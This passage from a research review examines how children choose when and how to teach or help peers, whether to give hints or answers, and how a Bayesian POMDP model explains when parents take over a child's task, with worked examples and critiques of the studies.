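Bridgers, Jara-Ettinger and Gweon found that children could also take account of difficulties they had not experienced. The children who had explored both toys themselves might have just assumed that a toy that was hard for them would be hard for the friend. That assumption would often be right, but it would fail if the child had been lucky, had got help, or was much better at such things than the friend.

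Other experiments support that result. After the main task in the tower experiment, Bennett-Pierre and colleagues asked the three- to five-year-olds which tower was harder or easier to make. About 82% answered correctly without having built either tower, and older children did better than younger ones. The researchers also describe earlier work in which children as young as four could judge how hard block structures were to build even when the structures were alike in height, shape or size, so the children must have considered the building process and not just how the result looked.

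A teacher also has to predict whether the learner will bother to explore. *In Pursuit of Knowledge* (Aboody, Zhou and Jara-Ettinger) tested whether four- and five-year-olds see exploring as something that takes effort. In two experiments with 144 participants, children judged that someone who turned down easily available information must already have known it, and that someone who went to more trouble for information must have wanted it more. Children younger than those Bridgers and colleagues tested therefore seem to understand that people explore when the knowledge is worth the effort. However, they used this idea to explain what someone had done, while a teacher has to use it to predict what someone will do.

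Five- to seven-year-olds look like much better maximisers than the three-year-olds who moved rocks for the kobo. Age probably explains some of the difference. *The cultural evolution of teaching* describes how children's ideas about teaching change over these years. Three-year-olds tend to treat having taught a game as proof that the other child has learned it. Four- and five-year-olds pay more attention to how the learner plays, and can infer from mistakes what the learner still doesn't know. By six or seven, children can explain teaching as a process.

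A child who assumes that every lesson works may choose the wrong toy. If a lesson succeeds only with probability $s$, and a learner whose lesson fails gives up, the gain becomes

$$G = (s - q)R + C - c$$

For the hard toy in the table, the gain drops from 8 to 3 if the lesson works half the time. If it works 30% of the time, the gain is 1, the same as for an easy toy with a lesson that never fails. A child who is bad at explaining the hard toy might therefore do just as well teaching the easy one.

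But the two experiments also differed in ways unrelated to age. The three-year-olds were helping a cartoon circle over a video call, whereas the older children had handled the toys themselves. Researchers would need to give both age groups the same task to find out how much of the improvement comes from a better understanding of learners.

### How much to show

Children can choose how much of a toy to teach, as well as whether to teach it. *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn* (Gweon, Fan and Kim, 2023) describes an experiment with a toy that had 20 buttons, only three of which played music. When the learner knew nothing about the toy, children pressed all 20 buttons, including the 17 that did nothing. When the learner already knew that only a few buttons worked, but not which ones, children pressed only the three that played music. Kane reports that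 children can adjust a lesson this way from age five.

Pressing the 17 dead buttons during a demonstration can save a learner time. A learner who sees only the three working buttons pressed, and hears music each time, may well conclude that every button plays music, and could then spend 17 presses finding out otherwise. If the learner already knows that most buttons are dead, the longer demonstration increases the lesson's cost term, $c$, and saves nothing.

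Learners also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out, which can cause a loss that the formula omits. Gweon and colleagues explain that when a teacher claims to know all about a complicated toy but demonstrates only one function, children infer that the toy has no others. They then explore it less than they would if the teacher were unfamiliar with the toy or had to stop halfway through. Suppose the toy has a second function worth $R_2$, which the learner would have found with probability $q_2$ without the lesson. If the lesson ends the search, the gain from teaching falls by $q_2 R_2$. Teaching the easy toy in the table gained the learner 1. With a 30% chance of finding a second function worth 5, the gain becomes 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the learner would be better off without the lesson.

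How often this happens seems to depend on the kind of lesson. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* compared demonstrations with instructed exploration. Teaching helped preschoolers use the evidence an adult had drawn their attention to, and it also constrained their exploration, but the paper concluded that teaching need not always do so. A lesson therefore risks the loss of $q_2 R_2$ but does not always cause it, and the teacher has to weigh that risk.

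A teacher who wants to leave part of a toy for discovery therefore has to let the learner know that there is more to find. Otherwise, the teacher could also seem unhelpful. In experiments that Gweon and colleagues describe, children rated a teacher who showed only one of a toy's several functions as less helpful than a teacher who showed the only function a toy had.

The hint can be very small. In another experiment that Kane recounts, an experimenter pressed an obvious button that made a toy light up, turned the toy away from the child, gasped and exclaimed, "That's so cool!" The child knew that the experimenter had already seen the light, inferred that something else had caused the surprise, and went looking for it. In a second version, the child tried the toy first, and then an adult who had apparently never seen it before also gasped. These children assumed that the adult had just found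 the obvious button, and they pressed only that one. A gasp from someone who already knows about the obvious button therefore raises $q$ with almost no effort, and the learner still makes the discovery.

### A challenge worth leaving

Contrary to the model's prediction, two of the older children in the toy experiments left the harder toy for the learner to explore. When the experimenters asked why, the children explained that the toy was a challenge and that the learner should get to try solving it. Stanford News quotes Gweon as calling this an intuition "that great teachers have".

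The model allows for noise, so two choices against it are not surprising. But noise does not explain the reasons the children gave. They counted a toy's difficulty as a reason *not* to teach it. In the formula, difficulty can only make a toy better to teach, because a higher cost of exploring and a lower chance of discovery both raise the gain from a lesson. A model that treats effort only as a cost therefore cannot represent the children's reasoning, whatever the value of $q$ and for any positive $C$.

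One repair is to add a reward for solving the problem alone, like the pleasure of working out a knot unaided in the shoe example. Call it $J$. A learner who explores now expects $q(R + J) - C$, and the gain from teaching becomes

$$G = (1 - q)R + C - c - qJ$$

Suppose that only the hard toy is challenging enough to bring this extra reward. The gain from teaching it is then $8 - 0.4J$, against 1 for the easy toy, so leaving the hard toy for the learner is better only if $J$ is above 17.5. The pleasure of solving the puzzle would have to be worth nearly twice as much as the toy. The threshold is this high because the learner will probably fail. For a learner with an 80% chance of success, the gain is $4 - 0.8J$, and $J$ only has to be above 3.75. The two children's choice therefore makes much more sense if they imagined a friend who could probably solve the problem.

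Alternatively, the effort may be enjoyable even when it fails, as it is for many people who do crosswords they never finish. $C$ would then be negative, but with a 40% chance of success it would have to be below −4 for the hard toy to be the better one to leave. The children may also have thought that the friend would get better at working out other toys, a later benefit that neither version of the formula includes.

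If the pleasure comes from succeeding, a teacher should leave hard problems only to learners who are likely to solve them, but the odds matter less if it comes from trying. Two children's remarks aren't enough to show which is true, and the children may have come up with their reasons only after the experimenters asked. Gweon told Stanford News that researchers cannot yet fully explain when people see the effort of learning as a negative and when as a positive.

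## Giving the answer or giving the method

A learner who asks for help with a toy may want to see it work or to know how to work it. Explaining how it works usually takes more effort than making it work. A child who weighs effort against reward on the learner's behalf should explain the toy to someone who wants to understand it, and simply make it work for someone who only wants to see what it does.

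### Showing the lights or teaching the toy

Gweon, Chu and Schulz (2014), in *To give a fish or to teach how to fish?*, tested this with 48 children aged four to six. Their toy had two blocks, two mats and two light boxes. The mats looked different, but on either one the blue block lit the red box and the yellow block lit the green box. One mat was beside the child. The other was about six feet away, and the child had to go round or climb onto a table to use it.

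Each child played with the toy for about a minute. The experimenter then brought out an Elmo puppet that knew nothing about the toy. She told half the children that Elmo wanted to see red and green lights and asked them to show him. She told the other half that Elmo wanted to learn how the toy works and asked them to teach him.

A child can show the lights using only the near mat. To teach Elmo what sets their colour, the child also has to use the far mat, because otherwise Elmo can't tell whether the mats matter. If the child puts the blue block only on the near mat and the yellow block only on the far one, either the block or the mat could be setting the colour. The child has to show at least three of the four pairings of block and mat to make clear which it is.

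| What the children did | Elmo wanted to see the lights | Elmo wanted to learn how the toy works |
|---|---|---|
| Average times they put a block on a mat | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Average times they used the far mat | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| Average trips between the mats | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Children who showed that the blocks set the colour | 4 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The experimenter made the choice in the paper's title, between giving a fish and teaching how to fish, by telling the children what Elmo wanted. The children had to work out what that required. The far mat was the same distance away for both groups, so the experiment varied the benefit of a trip to it but not the effort. In the helper's formula, a trip is worth making when $\rho \, \Delta U > c$, where $\Delta U$ is what the trip adds to the learner's utility and $c$ is the effort of making it. If Elmo only wants lights, $\Delta U$ is zero and the child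 should not make the trip. The results fit this, but they would also fit a child who would walk any distance to teach Elmo. The best sign that effort mattered is that the children showing the lights, who could have used either mat, used the near one more than two and a half times as often as the far one. Moving the far mat further away would be a more direct test.

It is also unclear how carefully the children chose what to show. Before Elmo appeared, they answered questions about what the blocks and mats did, and 11 of the 24 who later taught him got something wrong. These 11 demonstrated about as much as the 13 who answered correctly. But a child who doesn't know that the mats are interchangeable can't be using the far one to show that they are, so some of these children may have just tried everything. Gweon and colleagues think this is unlikely, because children who only wanted to do more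 could have stacked the blocks or slid them about, whereas the children asked to teach produced more informative pairings from the start.

Even younger children seem to understand that the learner's goal matters. Sierksma and Poorthuis (2025), in *Mastery‐Oriented or Outcome‐Oriented Help?*, describe an experiment in which two- and three-year-olds chose a helper for a puppet that wanted to learn to do something, such as pour water into a cup. The children tended to choose a helper who showed the puppet how to do it rather than one who did it for the puppet.

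### What the learner already knows

Children can shorten a lesson when the learner already knows part of it, but not all of them did so in the experiment with the 20-button toy. *Development of Children's Sensitivity to Overinformativeness in Learning and Teaching* (Gweon, Shafto and Schulz, 2018) reports that 14 of 20 five- and six-year-olds pressed every button for a learner who had never seen such toys, compared with 5 of 20 when the learner had watched them explore three similar toys. Among four-year-olds, 8 of 20 pressed every button in each case. *Children consider prior knowledge and the cost of information* (Gweon, Shafto and Schulz, 2014) had found similar proportions among 32 children, but the 2018 article builds on that work, so the two are not independent.

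In the 2018 article, 184 children also chose which of two toymakers they would rather learn from, one who pressed only the three working buttons or one who pressed all 20. When the learners already knew that only a few buttons worked, 48 of 72 five- to seven-year-olds chose the quicker toymaker. When the learners knew nothing, 27 of 71 did. Some children may have chosen the slower toymaker for informed learners because they thought certainty was worth 17 more presses, since a learner who sees only the working buttons has to infer that the others don't work. Those who chose the quicker toymaker for learners who knew nothing may have forgotten that the learners didn't share their own knowledge.

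The teachers in these experiments had to demonstrate the toy without explaining it, because the puppets supposedly spoke only "Jabberwocky". The 2014 paper points out that a teacher who can talk could press the three working buttons and say that the rest do nothing. The complete lesson would then take hardly more effort than the partial one. Experiments without speech may therefore exaggerate the effort needed to pass on a method.

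Children also adjust a lesson to how clever the learner is. *From Exploration to Instruction* (Gweon and Schulz, 2019) reports a follow-up in which 98 children aged four to six gave demonstrations that took more effort and were more informative when the observer was ordinary than when the observer was exceptionally intelligent. Presumably they expected the clever observer to work out the rest. Children can also judge a learner's ability without being told. Ronfard and Corriveau (2016) found that how much children teach in response to a learner's mistakes changes between ages three and five, as they get better at interpreting those mistakes.

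### When nobody asks them to teach

In most of these experiments, an adult asked the children to show or teach something. Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers*, let 336 children aged four to nine decide whether and how to help. They came from six societies, including a German town, Samburu herders in Kenya and Quechua farmers in Bolivia. Each child learned how to open a box, then watched a peer get stuck on the closed box during a marble game. The child could open the box for the peer, explain how to open it, do both or do nothing.

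Opening the box without explaining was the most common response everywhere, with an estimated probability ranging from 41% among German children to 70% among Quechua children. The probability of explaining without opening the box ranged from 9% to 19%. German children were far more likely than the others to both open the box and explain (34%, against 7% to 12%). Older children were generally more likely than younger ones to explain and less likely to just open the box, although they were about equally likely to help in some way.

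Zeidler and colleagues note that these differences match how adults teach in each place. German parents explain a lot in words, while children in the other five societies learn mostly by watching and joining in. This complicates the comparison because the researchers counted only spoken instructions as information about the box. A child who opens a box in front of someone used to learning by watching may be teaching as well as doing the task. The children also had little reason to pass on the method, because each of the two rounds had only one closed box and the peer would have had almost no chance to use it.

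### Who gets more help

*Competence-based helping* (Sierksma and Shutts, 2021) examined when children begin to give more help to a less able peer. The researchers gave each of 128 American children, aged four to eight, two levers. Each lever was supposedly connected to a room where another child was solving a puzzle or shooting balls into a hoop, and every push helped that child a little. A recording described one child as good at the task and the other as bad at it. The experimenter told participants they could help either child, both or neither, and then sat behind a curtain.

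Children under about five helped both peers equally on average, and older children gave more help to the less able peer. Among the four-year-olds who helped, 24% pushed more for the less able peer, 36% pushed more for the more able one and 40% pushed equally for both. Among children aged five and over, 62.9% pushed more for the less able peer.

The four-year-olds understood the situation. In a second experiment, 23 of 25 said that the less able child needed more help. In a third, the experimenter announced that one room was empty, and 23 of 28 never touched its lever, so they evidently knew what the levers were for. Sierksma and Shutts suggest that four-year-olds may put equal treatment first, or that a liking for able children may compete with their wish to help the less able. The helper's formula has no term for equality, so a helper who cared equally about both children and only wanted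 to do the most good would push wherever it helped more.

In Paulus's experiment, children aged three and a half already favoured the adult who had no drumstick. They could see what that adult was missing, while the children with the levers had to act on a description of someone's ability, which may be harder.

### Hints and answers

The levers measured how much children helped but not what kind of help they preferred to give. A child who wants to do more for a struggling classmate could do the task for them by giving more answers, or teach them by giving more hints.

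Sierksma (2023), in *Children perpetuate competence-based inequality when they help peers*, first tested whether children see a difference between getting a hint and getting the answer. In Study 1, 253 children aged six to nine watched animations in which an adult gave one group a hint and another group the correct answer. Some children said which group would learn more, and others said which was smarter. For both questions, they tended to pick the group that got the hint, although the youngest thought the two groups were equally smart.

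In Study 2, 80 children aged seven to nine acted as quizmaster for two peers they had never met, who they believed were real but were not. The children overheard an experimenter say that one peer had done well in an earlier quiz and the other had done badly. Each peer then asked for help five times, and each time the child sent either a hint or the correct answer. The instructions explained that hints teach someone to solve the puzzles and that answers let them carry on with the quiz. The children also knew that the puzzles were all similar and that nobody could ask for help in the second round. Study 3 used the same design with 41 children and a maths quiz, but the children were told outright that the first round was for practice.

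In both studies, the able peer got more hints than the struggling one. Sierksma's summary for young readers, *Can Helping Someone Ever Be a Bad Thing?* (2024), puts hints at 71.2% of the help given to the able peer and 52.7% for the struggling one. These figures match the overall average for the maths quiz. For the puzzle quiz, the published coefficients imply about 76% and 61%. The children gave the struggling peer at least as many hints as answers, but their preference for hints was weaker than with the able peer.

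The helper's effort can't explain the gap, because a hint and an answer each took one press of a button. Answers may be more common in a real classroom, where explaining a method takes longer. Each child helped both peers in turn, which made the contrast between them easy to notice. Sierksma notes that the effect might be smaller if each child helped only one. The children also never found out whether a hint had worked, so they couldn't revise their opinion of a peer's skill.

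Task difficulty affects children's choice of help much more than the learner's ability did in these quizzes. In three studies by Sierksma and Poorthuis, a total of 532 children aged 7 to 12 chose between giving hints and giving answers to peers working on word puzzles. Hints made up 86% to 88% of their help on easy puzzles and 39% to 42% on hard ones. They expected hints to be less certain to work on difficult tasks, and a struggling learner creates the same uncertainty on an ordinary task.

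### When an answer is the better help

A simple model shows when that uncertainty justifies giving the answer. Suppose an answer brings the learner a reward $R$ today and teaches nothing. A hint leads to success today with probability $h$ and costs the learner some effort $e$. It also raises the learner's chance of success by $g$ on each of $n$ similar tasks that the learner will later face alone. The advantage of the hint over the answer is then

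$$D = n g R - (1 - h)R - e$$

The first term is what the learner gains later, and the other two are what the learner gives up now by risking failure and having to work.

As an invented example, let $R = 10$. An able learner will probably succeed with a hint ($h = 0.9$, $e = 1$) but has little left to learn ($g = 0.1$). A struggling learner is more likely to fail and has to work harder ($h = 0.4$, $e = 3$), but could learn more ($g = 0.3$). This gives $D = n - 2$ for the able learner and $D = 3n - 9$ for the struggling learner. The percentages below assume $\rho = 1$ and the same noise level as before, $\kappa = 2$.

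| Similar tasks later | Able learner: $D$ | Predicted share of hints | Struggling learner: $D$ | Predicted share of hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 27% | −9 | 1% |
| 3 | 1 | 62% | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 82% | 6 | 95% |

If only today's task counts, both learners should get the answer, and the struggling learner has much more to lose from a hint. With five later tasks, both should get a hint, and the struggling learner has more to gain from it. With three, the predictions look quite like what the children did.

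This pattern counts against the idea that children considered only the current puzzle, since they would then have sent mostly answers to both peers. Either they gave some weight to later puzzles or they thought that solving a puzzle was rewarding in itself. The pattern doesn't show that children look exactly three puzzles ahead, because other numbers could also produce it.

It is harder to say whether the children were wrong to send the struggling peer so many answers. A hint on the first request could have helped with the next four puzzles and the whole second round. With the numbers above, that would make a hint better than an answer for both peers. But if a hint raised the struggling peer's later chances by only 5 percentage points, it would take more than 18 later puzzles to make up for not getting the answer. The peers weren't real, so nobody could measure how much a hint would have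 helped. Sierksma's conclusion that children perpetuate inequality is therefore right only if struggling peers can learn enough from hints to make up for getting fewer answers.

### Why struggling peers get more answers

One possible explanation is that children know hints teach more but give little weight to later puzzles, which amounts to a small $n$. Sierksma and Poorthuis think children are probably trying to meet a peer's short-term need. They also found that children tended to give the kind of help they would want themselves. Over 90% wanted a hint for an easy puzzle, but only about half did for a hard one. A child who would want the answer themselves presumably isn't giving it to a peer out of pity, and may just want to get on with the game.

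If children forgot that the peers would need the skill later, reminding them should have helped. The children in the maths quiz heard that the first round was for practice, and the gap between the peers was still about as large as in the puzzle quiz. But the subject had also changed, and there were only 41 children. In a better test, researchers would tell some children that the peers have one more puzzle to do and tell others that the peers have twenty. If a short horizon is the reason, hints should be more common in the second group, especially for the struggling peer, because each extra puzzle in the example above adds 3 to the hint's advantage for that peer and only 1 for the able one.

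Children might instead believe that the struggling peer can't improve, which would put $g$ near zero and make the number of later puzzles almost irrelevant. According to *Here, Let Me Do It for You*, adults may give a child the answer when they think the child might be unable to learn the skill, however hard the child tries. Sierksma asked the quizmasters whether each peer would always be that good or bad at the quiz. She also asked how well the struggling peer would do after a long time at a school that practised such problems a lot, and the able peer after a long time at one that never did. The children thought poor ability was *more* likely to change than good ability, and their answers did not reliably predict whether they sent hints.

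That makes a belief in fixed ability less plausible but doesn't rule it out. The answers to the different questions were only weakly related, so the questions may not have measured a single belief. A child can also be confident that years of practice would help someone and still doubt that one hint would. Researchers could ask children directly whether the hint would get this peer through this puzzle, and then whether it would get the peer through the next one. The first answer would show what the child believes about $h$, and the second what the child believes about $g$.

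In *How do children help each other?*, an article for the website BOLD, Sierksma recommends that adults teach children that abilities are not fixed, partly so that they give each other better help. The quiz results offer little support for this advice. In the only significant result about children's beliefs in their own ability, those who thought they could get better at maths distinguished more between the two peers, which is the opposite of what the advice would predict. This result only just reached significance, and Sierksma advises caution about it.

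Finally, children may want to spare the struggling peer an unpleasant experience. In the puzzle quiz, 72% thought an answer would make others happier than a hint, while 91% thought a hint would teach more, so many must have seen a conflict between pleasing the peers and teaching them. (They may have been wrong about what pleases people, since Sierksma and Poorthuis cite evidence that children dislike being given answers more than they dislike being given hints.) The children who expected hints to make others happier sent more of them, but to both peers alike, so this belief doesn't explain the gap. Sierksma suggests that the children may have pitied the struggling peer, but did not measure pity.

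The word-puzzle studies provide a little indirect evidence for pity. When puzzles were hard, Dutch children gave slightly fewer hints to Black peers than to white ones, and this difference appeared among children who particularly liked the Black peers. The children's beliefs about which group was smarter did not affect it. In a third study, children liked Middle Eastern peers less than white ones but gave both groups similar help. Sierksma and Poorthuis think warm feelings may come with pity, though they stress that the effects were small and not entirely consistent.

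Pity would be fairly easy to test by giving two peers the same poor record and having one sound upset and the other cheerful. If children want to relieve distress, they should send more answers to the upset peer, even with twenty puzzles left. A short horizon or a belief in fixed ability would give them no reason to treat the two peers differently, unless they took the upset voice as a sign that the peer was about to give up.

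## Deciding when to stop waiting and take over

Someone who lets another person try has to keep deciding whether to take over, whereas a quizmaster chooses between a hint and an answer only once per puzzle. When a friend fails to tie a shoe, a child who is watching can wait or tie it for them. If the child waits and the friend fails again, the child faces the same choice with more reason to doubt that the friend can do it.

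*When Bayesians take over* (Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) models how parents, rather than child helpers, decide when to take over from their own four- or five-year-old. A *takeover* ends the child's attempt by completing the task for them. Shachnai and colleagues think that the same parent can reasonably wait on one task and take over on the next. Earlier studies often attributed frequent takeovers to fixed traits, such as anxiety, or to a competitive culture. Shachnai and colleagues think anxiety and culture matter because they change the drawbacks and rewards a parent has in mind.

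### A hidden skill and a running estimate

The model is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which someone makes a series of decisions without seeing the true state. The hidden state is the child's skill, $p$, the probability that an attempt succeeds. The parent sees only whether each attempt succeeds, and after each failure either lets the child try again or takes over.

Since the parent doesn't know $p$, the model gives the parent a belief about it in the form of a *Beta distribution*, a curve over all the values from 0 to 1. Two numbers, $a$ and $b$, set its shape, and its average is

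$$E[p] = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Roughly speaking, $a$ counts the successes and $b$ the failures on which the belief rests. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so the parent considers every skill level equally likely and puts the chance of success at 50% on average. By Bayes' rule, each failure adds 1 to $b$:

$$\text{Beta}(a, b) \rightarrow \text{Beta}(a, b+1)$$

A parent who starts from Beta(1, 1) therefore lowers the estimate to 1/3 after one failure, 1/4 after two and 1/5 after three. A success would add 1 to $a$, but it also ends the task, so the estimate can only fall while the parent is waiting. It falls more slowly if the parent starts with more evidence. Beta(10, 10) also has an average of 50%, but three failures lower it only to 43%.

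### When another attempt is no longer worth it

If the child succeeds, the parent receives $r_{\text{success}}$, which covers the finished task and whatever the child gains from doing it alone, such as learning or pride. Taking over brings a smaller reward, $r_{\text{takeover}}$, because the task gets done without those gains. Each further attempt costs $r_c$ in time, frustration or anything else. The value of waiting is

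$$V_{\text{wait}} = -r_c + E[p]\, r_{\text{success}} + (1 - E[p])\, V_{\text{next}}$$

where $V_{\text{next}}$ is the value of the parent's better option after one more failure. That value depends on what the parent would do after the failure following it, and so on. Shachnai and colleagues solve this by working backwards. They pick a point so far ahead that the parent will surely have taken over, where the value is simply $r_{\text{takeover}}$. Then they step back one failure at a time, keeping the larger of $V_{\text{wait}}$ and $r_{\text{takeover}}$ at each step.

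Here is an example with invented numbers. The parent starts from Beta(1, 1), with $r_{\text{success}} = 1$, $r_{\text{takeover}} = 0$ and $r_c = 0.22$.

| Failures so far | $E[p]$ | Value of waiting | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/5 | −0.22 + 0.20 + 0.80 × 0 = −0.02 | Take over |
| 2 | 1/4 | −0.22 + 0.25 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.03 | Wait |
| 1 | 1/3 | −0.22 + 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.03 = 0.13 | Wait |
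| 0 | 1/2 | −0.22 + 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.13 = 0.35 | Wait |

The parent takes over after the third failure. If the child's own success is worth twice as much ($r_{\text{success}} = 2$), the parent takes over only after the eighth.

There is a short cut to these answers. Because the estimate can only fall, an attempt that isn't worth its cost now will not become worth it later. The parent should therefore take over as soon as

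$$E[p]\,(r_{\text{success}} - r_{\text{takeover}}) < r_c$$

This happens when the estimate drops below 22% in the first example and below 11% in the second. If a rushed morning doubled the penalty for waiting to 0.44, the parent in the first example would take over after a single failure.

The short cut also explains why uncertainty matters. A parent who knew $p$ exactly would learn nothing from a failure, so the comparison would never change and the parent would take over either at once or never. Only a parent who is unsure has a reason to wait and then stop. A parent with the better-supported belief Beta(10, 10) would let the child fail 26 times, although both parents start with an estimate of 50%.

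If $t^*$ is the number of failures after which the parent takes over, the probability of a takeover is

$$P(\text{takeover}) = (1 - p)^{t^*}$$

The parent's belief determines $t^*$, but $p$ is the child's true skill. With $t^* = 3$, the parent has a 12.5% chance of taking over from a child who succeeds on half of all attempts, and a 51% chance of taking over from one who succeeds on a fifth. With $t^* = 8$, these chances fall to 0.4% and 17%.

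The earlier helper's formula kept the learner's utility separate from the helper's own cost, with $\rho$ as the weight between them. The takeover model combines them in $r_c$, which can stand for the child's frustration or the parent's wasted time. The model can therefore predict that a parent will take over, but not whether the parent does it for the child's sake.

### Hockey clothes and a fun fact

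Shachnai and colleagues compared the model with the behaviour of 60 parents at a city children's museum, each with a child aged four or five. An experimenter told each pair that they would play a game, but that the child first had to put on hockey clothes. The game was a cover story to make parents less aware of being watched during the dressing. None of the children had worn hockey gear before. Putting it on took 11 subtasks, such as fastening a shinguard strap or pulling the chestguard over the head, and the researchers recorded which ones the parent completed. They estimated each subtask's difficulty by timing 20 other children who did all of them alone.

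Before the dressing began, each parent read a note with a "Fun Fact". Half the parents read that putting on clothes helps children develop life skills such as problem-solving and self-confidence, and the other half read that putting on the clothes would deepen their child's interaction with the museum. Both notes described a benefit to the child, so any difference between the groups should come from the mention of learning. After the activity, parents rated how capable their child was at putting on clothes, from 1 to 5.

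| Predictor | Effect on takeovers (coefficient) |
|---|---|
| Parent thinks the child is more capable | −1.06 |
| Subtask is harder | 0.47 |
| Note mentions learning | −0.47 |

All three effects are statistically significant and in the direction the model predicts. The coefficients are hard to turn into everyday quantities, but Leonard and Shachnai's *Over-engaged parenting and science achievement in early childhood* reports that presenting a task as a learning opportunity cut the average number of takeover actions from 8.6 to 4.4.

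*Pointing out learning opportunities reduces overparenting* (2024) had already reported the note's effect, using the same experiment. It also surveyed 77 parents, who reported taking over less on tasks they saw as greater learning opportunities, which were mostly academic. Many parents may not have thought of getting dressed as something to learn from, in which case a short note could do a lot to change their minds.

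Skill belief and difficulty also interacted (−0.38). Harder subtasks led to significantly more takeovers among parents who doubted their child's skill (0.89), but made no detectable difference among those who considered the child highly skilled (0.12). The short cut suggests that this is because a harder strap lowers the parent's estimate, but makes a takeover worthwhile only if the estimate was already just above the threshold. The note also had a clear effect among parents who doubted their child (−0.83) and almost none among confident parents (−0.08), though this interaction was only marginally significant.

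The evidence for the note's effect is stronger than the evidence for the effect of parents' beliefs about skill, because the researchers assigned the notes at random but asked about skill only after the dressing. A parent who has just fastened most of the straps may conclude that the child isn't very capable, or may say so to justify having stepped in. Leonard and Shachnai's project summary describes a better test, in which researchers raised parents' expectations of their child's competence. Those parents averaged 9.0 takeover actions, compared with 12.3 and 14.1 in two comparison groups. If that result holds up in a full report, parents' beliefs about their child's skill do influence how often they take over.

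### How closely the model fits

Shachnai and colleagues compared their full model with three simpler ones. The first left out the parents' skill ratings, the second set all subtasks to the same difficulty, and in the third, parents took over at random with a fixed probability. Only the full model reproduced both the effects of skill belief, difficulty and the note and the way those effects combined.

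The random model did reproduce the effect of difficulty, presumably because a slow subtask gives a parent more time to step in. Parents taking over more on hard subtasks is therefore weak evidence that they are weighing anything. The effects of the note and of beliefs about skill are stronger evidence, because a parent who acts at random would show neither.

The paper mostly compares the models by whether their curves have the right general shape, and it gives no score for how closely they match the data. The fitted numbers are also odd. Shachnai and colleagues treated each second as one attempt, so a subtask that takes children 20 seconds on average has $p = 1/20$. They fixed $r_{\text{takeover}}$ at 0 and $r_{\text{success}}$ at 1. The best fit then set the cost of waiting at 0.001 per second and added 20 to the reward for success for parents who had read a short note about learning, which,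 taken literally, means the note made the child's success worth 21 times as much to them.

The parents' beliefs in the fitted model are stranger still. A parent who gave the top rating of 5 starts with the correct $p$, but a parent who gave a 4 starts with $p^2$, one who gave a 3 with $p^3$, and so on. Applying the short cut to these settings gives the following predictions for a 20-second subtask:

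| Rating of the child | Parent's estimate per second | Museum note | Learning note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 20 | Wait | Wait |
| 4 | 1 in 400 | Wait | Wait |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | Take over at once | Wait |
| 2 | 1 in 160,000 | Take over at once | Take over at once |

The pattern is sensible, and it shows how the note can matter for some parents and not for others. But a child with a 1 in 400 chance of fastening the strap each second would take nearly seven minutes on average, and one with a 1 in 8,000 chance would take more than two hours. Hardly any parent can believe the first about a child they rate 4 out of 5, or the second about a child they rate 3 out of 5. The settings help the model produce curves of the right shape, but they can't be measurements of what parents think.

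The experiment also did not test the most distinctive part of the model, in which parents revise their estimate after each failure and take over when it has fallen far enough. The researchers analysed which subtasks parents completed, but not how many failed attempts came first. The fitted model also starts each subtask from the parent's overall rating, as if the parent had learned nothing from the previous subtask. The two shinguards have the same straps, so a parent who has just watched the child fasten the first shinguard should be more willing to wait on the second. Comparing the two would test fairly directly whether parents update their beliefs.

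### A skill that never improves

This model assumes that the child's skill stays the same throughout a task, so a failed attempt can only lower the parent's estimate of it. In reality, the child may also learn from failed attempts. Suppose the parent knows that the child has a 15% chance of success, with the same rewards and cost as in the first example. If the child's skill is fixed, the parent should take over at once, because 15% is below the 22% threshold. But if each failed attempt raises the child's chance by 5 percentage points, waiting is worth 0.14 and the parent should let the child carry on. The short cut no longer works, because an attempt can be worth making just to improve the child's chance on the next one.

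Some models include such improvement. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) describes a POMDP for an AI coach in which the learner's hidden skill can change after each success or failure. The coach trains on simulated learners, but modelling how people at different skill levels behave remains an open problem, according to the paper. Similarly, a parent who watches a child fail four times can't tell from the failures alone how much the child has learned.

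The takeover model includes what the child learns only as part of $r_{\text{success}}$. A child who struggles for two minutes before the parent steps in therefore counts as having learned nothing, as does a child who watches closely while the parent fastens the strap. Whether the child will need the skill again also makes no difference in the model. *The cognitive science of caregiving*, by Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, describes a separate model by Kleiman-Weiner that adds a later period in which the learner has to act alone.

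Nobody appears to have tested the takeover model on children who help. The closest evidence is about what children expect of others. Kim, Sodian and Paulus (2014), in *Does he need help or can he help himself?*, told 51 children stories in which one person failed at something, for example because an object was out of reach, while another looked on. Children aged three and a half mostly expected the onlooker to help. Those aged four and a half and five and a half were equally likely to expect the onlooker to help or the person to manage alone. The older children evidently thought the person might manage alone, but they were finishing a story and did not have to decide how long to wait.

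A test with child helpers would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could tell each child that a peer had opened either most or few of the earlier locks in a series, then have the child watch the peer struggle with the rest. They could count the peer's failures before the child stepped in. If the model applies to children, they should wait longer for a peer with a better record. They should also step in sooner if waiting reduces their own playtime.

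### Parents who expect too little

In the takeover model, parents always choose sensibly given what they believe and value. The model can therefore explain mistaken takeovers only by a wrong belief or a wrong idea of what is at stake. In their part of Gopnik and colleagues' summary of work with more than 400 American parents, Shachnai and Leonard claim that both occur. They write that parents' beliefs about their child's ability, and about the reward of independent effort, are "often miscalibrated", which leads to unnecessary takeovers.

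There is fairly good evidence that parents underestimate what young children can do. In *Parents underestimate young children's abilities which may undermine their parenting practices*, Shachnai, Belluck and Leonard showed 100 parents of four- and five-year-olds videos introducing the hockey clothes and a set of block puzzles, then asked how much of each task their child could do with only verbal guidance. The parents also judged everyday tasks, such as buttoning a shirt, which early-childhood specialists consider within reach at that age. On average, the parents' estimates were about 20 percentage points too low. They were further off for practical tasks than for academic ones, and for new tasks than for familiar ones.

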